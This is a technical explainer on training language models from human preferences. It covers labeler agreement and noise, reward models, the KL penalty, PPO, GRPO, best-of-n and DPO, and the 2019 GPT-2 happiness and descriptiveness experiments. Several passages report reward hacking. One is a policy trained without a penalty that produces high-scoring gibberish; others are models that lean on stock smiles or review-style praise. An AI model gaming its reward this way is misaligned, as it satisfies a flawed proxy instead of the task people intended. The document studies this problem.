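| Two labelers | 38% (±2) |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% (±5) |
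| Two researchers | 62% (±5) |

These figures come from the paper's table of agreement rates. Its main text instead gives 38% for researchers and labelers.

A rough calculation shows how much noise this implies. Suppose every question has one best answer, and that people who miss it choose evenly among the other three. If a labeler finds the best answer with probability p, two labelers agree with probability

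p² + (1 − p)²/3.

Under these assumptions, labelers who agree with each other 38% of the time find the best answer about 56% of the time, and researchers who agree with each other 62% of the time find it about 78% of the time. A researcher and a labeler should then agree 47% of the time, which is within the error of the measured 44%. Not all real questions fit these assumptions, since some have two or three equally good answers.

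Later projects reported higher agreement, but mostly on pairs, where chance gives 50%. Labelers agreed 72% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' training data and about 73% of the time in the InstructGPT project. For comparison, two labelers who followed the four scores in the worked example would agree 40% of the time when choosing among all four continuations, and 63% of the time when choosing between two of them. The later labelers were therefore more consistent, but by less than the jump from 38% to 72% suggests. The tasks also differed, so not all of the improvement is due to better labeling.

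### What random errors do to the scores

Random labeling errors shrink the gaps between scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every score difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that labelers who ranked a pair correctly 90% of the time would then do so only 75% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons still produce the correct ranking under mild conditions if the noise follows the same distribution for every option. Normalizing the scores then widens the gaps again, so the gaps in the finished reward can be just as large with careless labelers as with careful ones.

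Noisy labels mean that a project needs more comparisons, and real projects have limited data. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend seen with clean labels persisted but fit slightly less well, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting labels at random at a 25% rate lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 80.4%, and heavier noise lowered it much more.

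Some errors have nothing to do with how close the options are, such as clicking the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability for a pair to

0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.05.

With this change, no single label can add more than about 3 to the loss. Otherwise, a wrong label on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would add about 10 and could distort the fit.

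Stiennon and colleagues found that labels people gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but still better to keep than to throw out. Removing workers with poor agreement rates did not help either.

### When labelers weigh qualities differently

Asking several people the same question reduces random errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common answer among three labelers matched the researchers' answer 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. They still usually collected only one label per question so they could cover more questions.

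Extra labels don't help when people disagree about what matters. Suppose labelers compare couplet A, which has a perfect rhyme but is dull, with couplet B, which has a near rhyme and a striking image. The 60% of labelers who care most about rhyme always choose A, and the other 40% always choose B. The fitted score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would be the same if every labeler slightly preferred A but chose B by accident 40% of the time. The score difference therefore doesn't show whether 40% of labelers prefer B or none do, and collecting more labels would only confirm the 60%.

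Taking a majority vote hides the split further. If three of these labelers vote on each question, A wins about 65% of the time and the difference grows to 0.61. With a large enough panel, A would win nearly every time. Reward models can hide disagreement even without a vote. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between two responses' scores was similar whether labelers agreed or were divided, even when the models were trained on every individual label.

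Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice or which quality they cared about. They proved that with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify which option is best on average, because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much.

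The reward model still ranks the options, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how. With unlimited comparisons of pairs and no restrictions on the scores, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by how often each beats a randomly chosen rival. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. For example, suppose that labelers would rank three couplets like this:

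| Couplet | 55% of labelers | 45% of labelers | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daring | 1st | 3rd | 55% |
| Plain | 2nd | 1st | 72.5% |
| Clumsy | 3rd | 2nd | 22.5% |

The plain couplet gets the highest score, although most labelers prefer the daring one when they compare the two directly. Critics of the Borda count object that it favors bland options that few people dislike over distinctive ones that divide opinion, and this is a problem for anyone who wants surprising verse.

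However, the result depends on how labelers are asked to compare the couplets. If they saw all three together and picked the best, the daring one would win 55% of the time and get the highest score. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose among four continuations, which has a somewhat similar effect because a continuation that always comes second is never chosen.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the choices. People may prefer A to B for its rhyme, B to C for its mood, and C to A for its meaning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choice rates. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the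 time, the closest fit gives all three the same score and so predicts that labelers have no preference among them.

One partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each text. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some labelers had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless. They estimated that the text itself could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when they mixed the two without marking which was which. The drop showed that the labels followed conflicting standards, but not which standard a trainer should prefer.

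Ziegler and colleagues suggest that labelers could describe what is wrong with a text or correct it, instead of comparing texts. Two people who disagree about which of a summary's flaws is worse may still agree that both are flaws.

### Checking the labelers

Ziegler and colleagues hired labelers through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, who then answered many questions. It took the questions on which several of them agreed and mixed these in with the real ones as benchmarks. Freelancers who did badly on the benchmarks lost access to the task. Scale also adjusted how many benchmark questions each person saw, based partly on its confidence in that person's work.

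Benchmarks catch people who click at random, but they are less useful for testing how well labelers judge close comparisons, because questions that the trusted labelers disagreed on were not used as benchmarks. They also add to the cost of labeling. The 5,000 comparisons do not include benchmark answers or the discarded work of poor labelers, and for a short training run these extra labels can easily outnumber the ones used.

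Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely. New labelers completed paid training in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could later ask questions in a shared chat room, and 10–20% of their work came from a common pool so the team could compare them. To check whether labelers' standards shifted over the months, the researchers included comparisons between the same two sources, an early model and the human-written summaries, in most batches. The share of labelers preferring each source stayed about constant, which suggests that their standards did too.

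### Offline, online and batched collection

In offline collection, labelers judge only samples from the original model, and the reward model is finished before the language model's training begins. This is simple, but the language model soon writes text unlike anything the labelers saw, and the reward model may score it inaccurately. In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment, a reward model trained this way led the agent to play endless volleys.

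Online collection continues during training. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels fastest at the start, when the language model was changing most. If N₀ is the number of labels before training and N is the final number, the target after n of the two million samples was

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²).

Halfway through training, the team would have three-quarters of the additional labels. If labeling fell behind, the team paused training. They retrained the reward model 19 times during the process, each time starting from the pretrained model and using all the labels collected so far.

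The online system was hard to run. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the language model's training could stop the whole system. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have used some of that person's answers. Benchmark questions also became easier to spot, because they came from the original model while the real questions came from the updated model.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches would be a better compromise. The team would collect labels on the original model's samples, train the reward model, and keep it fixed while training the language model. Labelers would then judge samples from the new language model, and the cycle would repeat. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches the following year, which gave them time to check labels before using them. Some of the later comparisons were harder to judge. Labelers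 and researchers agreed on only about 65% of the most difficult pairs, in which both samples came from the same trained model, compared with about 85% of the easiest.

Commercial projects still work in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons weekly for six weeks, at a cost of about $500,000 for a fairly small order. Developers use the first deliveries to refine the instructions, and expect to throw away more of the early data than the later data.

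## Training the language model on the learned reward

The last step is to train the language model on the reward model's scores. A reward model fitted to a few thousand choices gives high scores to some text that nobody would want, so developers add a penalty for diverging from the original model.

### The reward and the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy, the language model being fine-tuned, on the reward

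R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy assigns probability π(y|x) to the continuation y, and the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, assigns it probability ρ(y|x). β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose training has made the policy 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain continuation. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.46. The continuation has to score 0.46 higher to offset the penalty, which is nearly half a standard deviation of the scores for the starting model's own text.

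The average of log(π/ρ) over continuations sampled from the policy is the KL divergence, KL(π, ρ). It is zero when the two models give every continuation the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The penalty preserves variety, because a policy that always wrote the same continuation would give that continuation a far higher probability than the reference model does. It also keeps the policy's text close to the text that labelers compared, where the reward model is most reliable. In the style tasks, labelers judged only how happy or how descriptive a continuation was, so a cheerful sentence unrelated to the passage could win. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the reference model rarely writes unrelated sentences.

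### The best possible policy

For any β, a short calculation gives the policy with the highest average R. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, go through it step by step. The goal is to maximize the average of r − β log(π/ρ) over the policy's own continuations. Dividing by −β turns this into minimizing the average of

log(π/ρ) − r/β = log(π / (ρ exp(r/β))).

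The values of ρ exp(r/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Let Z(x) be their sum over all continuations of the passage. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π, π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each continuation its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

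The formula also shows that the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores for each passage has no effect, because it multiplies every term and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens.

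### An example with three continuations

Let the reference model write a flat continuation 90% of the time, a pleasant one 9% of the time and a joyful one 1% of the time. The reward model gives them scores of 0, 2 and 4. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Flat | Pleasant | Joyful | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 | 0 |
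| 2 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 1.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 3.62 | 3.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.99 | 4.58 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.90 × e⁰ = 0.90, 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.67 and 0.01 × e⁴ ≈ 0.55. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 2.11, gives the percentages. At β = 0.5, the exponents double, so the joyful continuation's multiplier rises from 55 to 2,981.

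A fairly small change in β can therefore make a rare output the most likely one. The joyful continuation is the least likely of the three at β = 1 and becomes the most likely just below β = 0.89. This is good if the continuation really is joyful. But the same shift happens if it is a string of exclamation marks that the reward model has overrated, so a policy that looked fine at one value of β may write little except exclamation marks at half that value.

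In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this exponential effect that a trained model can lose its variety even when the training algorithm, which people often blame, works perfectly. At a low β, the best policy itself puts nearly all its probability on one kind of output.

The KL penalty also preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among equally good outputs. If a fresh rhyme and a stock rhyme both score 4, and the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the stock one, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every penalty weight β. One remedy is to raise the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely writes.

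### A Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the new evidence, then rescaling. The formula for π* has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The best policy is then the reference model updated on the information that the text should be good.

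This reading is exact when r is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would call a continuation cheerful and β = 1. The best policy then produces the same distribution of text as sampling from the reference model and keeping only the continuations that a reader called cheerful. At β = 0.5, two readers would have to independently call a continuation cheerful for it to be kept, so a lower β acts like stronger evidence.

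Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why training on the reward alone goes wrong. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring text, or picks among several if they tie. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a model asked for happy sentences would keep writing the single happiest one, and this lack of variety is undesirable. They argue that the penalty contributes more to the method's success than maximizing reward does, because other methods that aim at a target distribution also work well without reinforcement learning.

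They acknowledge that their account offers little help with choosing β and does not explain why the average reward in one large project grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. It also describes where training ends up if it runs to completion, but real runs usually stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. The penalty also does not guarantee variety. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it only opposes the pull toward a single outcome and needs careful tuning to succeed.

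### Proximal policy optimization

The policy learns from its own samples, but choosing a token is a discrete step, so there is no smooth path along which to adjust the parameters directly for a better score. Reinforcement learning gets around this by making the choices that led to good scores more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works like this:

1. The policy writes continuations for a batch of passages. In the style tasks, each batch had 1,024.
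2. The reward model scores each continuation, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, called the value function, estimates how much reward the policy should expect at each point in the text. If the result is better than expected, the tokens that led to it get a positive advantage. If it is worse, they get a negative one.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, but only up to a limit.
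5. After a few passes over the batch, the updated policy writes a new one.

Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. Their two million samples therefore came to about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

The limit in step 4 is what distinguishes PPO from simpler methods. Let q be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

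min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" replaces any q outside the range with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, the formula gives no further credit once the probability passes 12%. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that updates would otherwise be too large. The advantages come from text that the old policy wrote, and they become a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot.

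Clipping doesn't replace the KL penalty, which always compares the policy with the original model. Clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, so many small steps in one direction can still take it a long way. For example, twelve increases of 20% would raise a token's probability from 10% to 89%.

PPO takes a lot of compute and memory to run. It needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function, and the value function is often another network as large as the policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a learned value function as part of PPO in practice.

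### Group relative policy optimization

The Chinese company DeepSeek found a way to do without the value function. Its paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt and training compares them with one another. The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

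For example, if four continuations score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so the advantages are 1.52, 0.17, −0.51 and −1.18. The update makes every token of the first continuation more likely and every token of the last less likely. The rest of the update resembles PPO, including the clipping.

Subtracting the group's mean also cancels any constant that the reward model adds for a particular passage. With PPO, the value function has to learn those constants.

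Dividing by the standard deviation is less clearly helpful for style. Scores of 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 and 0 give the same four advantages as the scores above. If the continuations are about equally cheerful, the tiny gaps between their scores may be mostly error, but GRPO gives them as much weight as large gaps. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) leave out the division in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

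GRPO saves memory but needs more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It also usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from each reward. Some projects, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it in its description of the method. Both papers train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward stays accurate however far the policy moves. A learned reward for mood can become less accurate as the policy moves, and without the penalty nothing would keep the text on topic.

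Programs that check answers are now a standard source of reward. The RLHF Book divides training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and describes preference fine-tuning as largely about style. GRPO became popular through its use in mathematics, but it needs only a number for each output, which can come from a reward model or a program. Some verse systems use GRPO with a rhyme checker.

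### Adjusting β during training

Choosing β in advance does not determine how far the policy will move. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. They therefore chose a target KL for some experiments and let a controller adjust β:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

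new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

With a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 9, the error e is −0.1, so β falls by 1% and the policy can diverge slightly more. At 15 nats, the error would be 0.5, but it is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. No single step changes β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. Adjusting β slowly makes sense because the best policy can change sharply with β.

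The targets were 10 nats for happy text and 6 for descriptive text. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats is about 0.42 per token, so the policy is typically about 1.5 times as likely as the reference model to choose each token it writes. Over the whole continuation, these ratios multiply to about 22,000.

A KL target makes runs comparable, but someone has to choose its value. A higher KL allowed more reward but made the text less natural. Neither the reward model nor the formula for π* determines how to balance the two.

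### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use the reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n continuations, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is a useful comparison for any training method because it shows how much the reward model can improve the output without reinforcement learning.

Many papers state that best-of-n has a KL divergence of exactly

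log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the better output becomes almost certain and the KL divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n samples are nearly always different, as with long texts from a varied model.

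With n = 16, the three continuations from the earlier example would appear 18.5%, 66.6% and 14.9% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.44 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. The joyful continuation appears much less often than under the best policy at β = 0.5, because best-of-n can select it only if the reference model happens to write it. Best-of-n is also less sensitive to a single absurdly high score, because it ignores the size of the score differences. If the joyful continuation scored 400 instead of 4, these percentages would stay the same, whereas π* would put almost all its probability on it.

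Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-n beats a single sample from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. A win here means a higher reward, so people could prefer the best-of-n sample less often than this if the reward model is wrong.

Studies that Beirami and colleagues cite found that best-of-n balances win rate and KL divergence very well, often better than reinforcement learning does. Its drawback is that it has to generate many samples for every output. To reach the KL divergence of 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for happy text, best-of-n would need at least 60,000 samples per continuation, whereas a trained policy needs one.

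### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), turns the formula for the best policy around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

So a policy that is optimal for some reward also reveals that reward, apart from the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute. The Bradley–Terry model removes this obstacle because it uses only the difference between two scores for the same passage, and Z(x) is the same for both. If a labeler chose y_w over y_l, the predicted probability of that choice is

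P = σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x))),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The loss is −log P, just as for a reward model, except that training now adjusts the language model itself.

The three continuations show how a policy can store scores in the changes to its probabilities. At β = 1, the probability of the joyful continuation rose from 1% to 25.9%, a factor of about 25.9, and that of the flat one fell from 90% to 42.6%, a factor of about 0.47. The natural logarithms of these factors differ by 4, which is the difference between the two scores.

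At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so P is 50% for every pair. Each update makes the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way around. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting on summaries, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until it ran out of space.

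The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected texts. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that this gap can grow while the chosen text becomes less likely, provided that the rejected text's probability falls faster. For example, the loss improves if the chosen couplet drops to half its original probability and the rejected one drops to a twentieth. The lost probability has to go to other texts, which labelers may never have seen.

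*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible outputs, the third of which the reference model never produces. If the only comparison favors the first output over the second, a policy that produces the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time achieves the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO would avoid this policy because the KL penalty on the third output is infinite. DPO is derived from the same penalized objective, but it applies the penalty only through the texts in its data.

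### The IMDb sentiment experiment

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task much like the 2019 one, writing positive movie reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews and gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review to continue. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers, so the true reward was known. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Comparing the classifier's scores within each set of four gave six preference pairs, or 150,000 in total.

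The researchers used DPO to train the language model on these pairs. For comparison, they also ran PPO, both with a reward model trained on the same pairs and with the classifier's own scores as the reward. Any method can raise the reward by moving the language model further from the reference model, so they varied the strictness of the penalty for this across runs and recorded the reward and the KL divergence every 100 training steps. They did 22 runs in total, including some with simpler methods.

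DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even beat the version of PPO that had access to the classifier. That version had a perfect reward, so errors in a reward model can't explain why it fell short. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same best policy here, so this PPO had not reached it. Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar shortfall in 2019 when they trained a small model on a classifier's scores. PPO was well below the calculated optimum after two million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

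The result was good evidence that DPO could optimize a simple, consistent preference efficiently. It was weaker evidence about human preferences for style, because the classifier's preferences were always consistent and 150,000 pairs is far more than the 5,000 choices in the 2019 style experiments. The same classifier also measured success, so a model could have done well by writing strange reviews that got high scores. Rafailov and colleagues used human judges for summaries of forum posts, and they preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

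### Later comparisons of DPO and PPO

DPO quickly became popular because it is much simpler to run, but later comparisons were less favorable to it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained both methods on the same data, with up to about 61,000 preference comparisons from each dataset. PPO did better on average. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety, 1.3 on reasoning and 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, but was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. These differences are modest, and they limit the IMDb result to its setting rather than contradict it.

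Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when each method should perform better. With unlimited data and networks flexible enough to represent the right answer, DPO and training with a reward model are equally good. If only the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences, DPO does at least as well because it doesn't use one. If only the policy is too limited, training with a reward model does at least as well.

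They also found that DPO can need more data than learning a reward model first. In an example they constructed, the true reward depends on only k of d features of the text. After n comparisons, a reward model designed to look for a few important features has an error proportional to about k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. With 3 relevant features out of 1,000, these are roughly 21/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors. The reward model has this advantage only if it is designed that way, and it's unclear how closely mood or rhyme resembles the example.

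DPO may also do worse because it usually trains on old samples. PPO and GRPO learn from text that the current policy just wrote, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these factors by running DPO with fresh samples, starting from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For everyday chatbot requests, a reward model scored the new outputs, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected texts. For math problems, a program checked the answers.

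| Training | Win rate on chatbot requests | Accuracy on math |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, fixed samples | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. Fresh samples made a much bigger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO's lead over GRPO is tentative, because GRPO scored higher on another chatbot test when GPT-4o was the judge. Updating the sampling model every 10 steps worked almost as well as updating it every step, and it makes the work easier to spread across many computers.

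However, each new set of samples has to be judged, and people can't compare outputs every few training steps, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for the chatbot requests. A developer who wants DPO's best results on a property such as mood will therefore probably need to train a separate reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

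## The 2019 experiments on happy and descriptive text

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty to make GPT-2 write happier or more descriptive fiction. They first tested the method with a program instead of human labelers, so that they could check the result against a known reward.

### Preparing the model

GPT-2 was originally trained on web pages. Before using any human preferences, the team trained the 774-million-parameter version further on the novels in BookCorpus. This adapted model was the starting point for the tuned models and the baseline in later comparisons, so a tuned model could not win just by sounding more like a novel.

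The team also made the model's word choice less random. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, favors tokens that were already likely. The team used a temperature of 0.7, which makes a token that was four times as likely as another about seven times as likely. The baseline used the same temperature.

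### A classifier in place of people

When people supply the labels, nobody knows the true reward. A bad result could come from the labels, the reward model or the training of the policy. In the mock sentiment task, a small classifier played the labeler instead. It had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and the reward was its log odds:

r = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability, according to the classifier, that the text is positive. A p of 50% gives a reward of 0, and 99% gives 4.6.

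The simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the highest reward, so its choices contained no noise. The team ran this task with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a KL target of 8 nats and five random seeds. For comparison, they trained policies directly on the classifier's scores. A reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well as the classifier. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward, as Christiano and colleagues had also found.

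The human experiments needed only 5,000 choices, even though people make mistakes and the simulated labeler made none. But the mock task had a stricter standard, because its reward model had to match one network's scores closely enough for the policy to do as well as with direct training. The human-trained policy only had to write text that labelers preferred. The smaller model may also have represented mood less well.

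Knowing the reward also let the team estimate the best score possible at each KL divergence. They drew many continuations from the reference model and gave each one the weight w = exp(r/β), as in the formula for the best policy. The best policy's average reward is then roughly

(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

PPO had not reached this estimated optimum after two million samples. The human experiments also stopped at two million, so those policies could probably have improved further too. The estimate works only at modest KL divergences, because at higher ones the best continuations are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

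The team also tried the mock task without a KL penalty. The policy then continued every printed passage with the same string, which starts "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave such text an average reward of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. Using log odds as the reward encourages this because log odds keep rising after a text is clearly positive. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.97% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 97%.

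A bonus for varied output did not keep the text readable. The policy still wrote gibberish, now with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly".

### Results with human labelers

The team returned to the 774-million-parameter model for the human experiments. The 5,000 labels include the repeated questions used to measure agreement, so they cover about 4,200 different questions.

To compare two models, the team took 1,024 passages from a part of BookCorpus reserved for testing. Labelers saw two continuations from each model in random order and picked the best of the four. Three labelers answered each question, and the majority decided which model won:

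| Comparison | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labels against no tuning | 88% to 12% | 86% to 14% |
| 5,000 labels against the review classifier | 77% to 23% | not tested |
| 5,000 labels against 20,000 | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |
| 5,000 labels, offline against online | 50% to 50% | 48% to 52% |

Majority votes make preferences look stronger than they are. If each labeler independently favors a model with probability q, the majority of three favors it with probability

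3q² − 2q³.

An 88% win rate therefore means that individual labelers favored the tuned model about 78% of the time if all passages are equally easy to judge, and somewhat more often if some are easier than others.

Labelers chose the same continuation only 38% of the time on questions in which the pretrained model wrote all four continuations, and often none of the four was especially happy. Choosing is easier when two of the four contain smiling people, so a figure as high as 78% is consistent with that low agreement.

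Quadrupling the number of labels made little difference, probably because the pretrained model already represented mood. The test may also have missed a small improvement, because the result moves toward 50% when labelers struggle to choose between two happy texts. Online collection made no clear difference either, although it mattered for the summaries in the same project. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks need so little data.

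With 1,024 passages, the standard error on an even split is about 1.6 percentage points, so the differences in the last two rows could easily be chance. The researchers considered variation between training runs the largest source of error, and they left out error bars because they had no estimate of it. This variation may be considerable. With 2,500 labels, the happy model did well but the descriptive one did badly, which the researchers attributed to bad luck in reinforcement learning. Variation that large could also hide a benefit from using 20,000 labels, but it is much less likely to explain win rates of 88% and 86% on two separate tasks.

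### What the tuned models wrote

In the police station scene, the pretrained model wrote "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" The model tuned for happiness wrote "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased", which is clearly happier and fits the scene.

The other samples suggest that the model had learned a narrow kind of happiness. The paper prints nine of the model's continuations, three for each of three randomly chosen passages, and seven contain some form of the word "smile". None of the nine from the pretrained model do. Adding a smile is an easy way to cheer up a passage, since most scenes in novels contain people and a smile takes only a few words to describe. The remaining two samples praise a local politician, in one case as "a very nice guy, a true gentleman", in a conversation that began with a complaint about somebody's lack of backbone.

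The descriptive model's writing also had recurring patterns. In one passage, a traveler named Ailia looks back to check that nobody is following. The pretrained model continued, "There were no signs of anyone." The tuned model wrote, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight," which is more vivid, but the passage doesn't mention anyone named Kaya. All nine printed descriptive samples mention a part of the body, such as eyes, hands or lips. None describes a smell, although the labelers' instructions listed smells among the details to look for.

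Nine samples are too few to measure how common these habits were. The human evaluation would not have revealed them either, because each question was about a single passage. A labeler had no reason to mark down a detail, such as a smiling constable, for recurring across passages.

### Human choices against a ready-made program

The 88% result shows that training made the text more like what labelers wanted, but not that their choices were necessary. A sentiment classifier was already available and could score millions of samples for almost nothing. The 77% result is the paper's best direct evidence that human labels were worth collecting, because it compares two models trained to write positive text, one with a reward learned from people and the other with the classifier's scores.

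The samples show that the classifier-trained model had learned to write in the style of a positive customer review, even where this didn't fit the passage. In the third passage, Ailia rises to her feet in front of a man named Gunnar, "as calmly as possible". The model continued, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In the conversation about the politician, it wrote, "I love that story. You should read it again."

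The comparison therefore shows that this classifier was a poor fit for fiction. A classifier trained on labeled passages from novels might have done much better, but the experiment did not include one.

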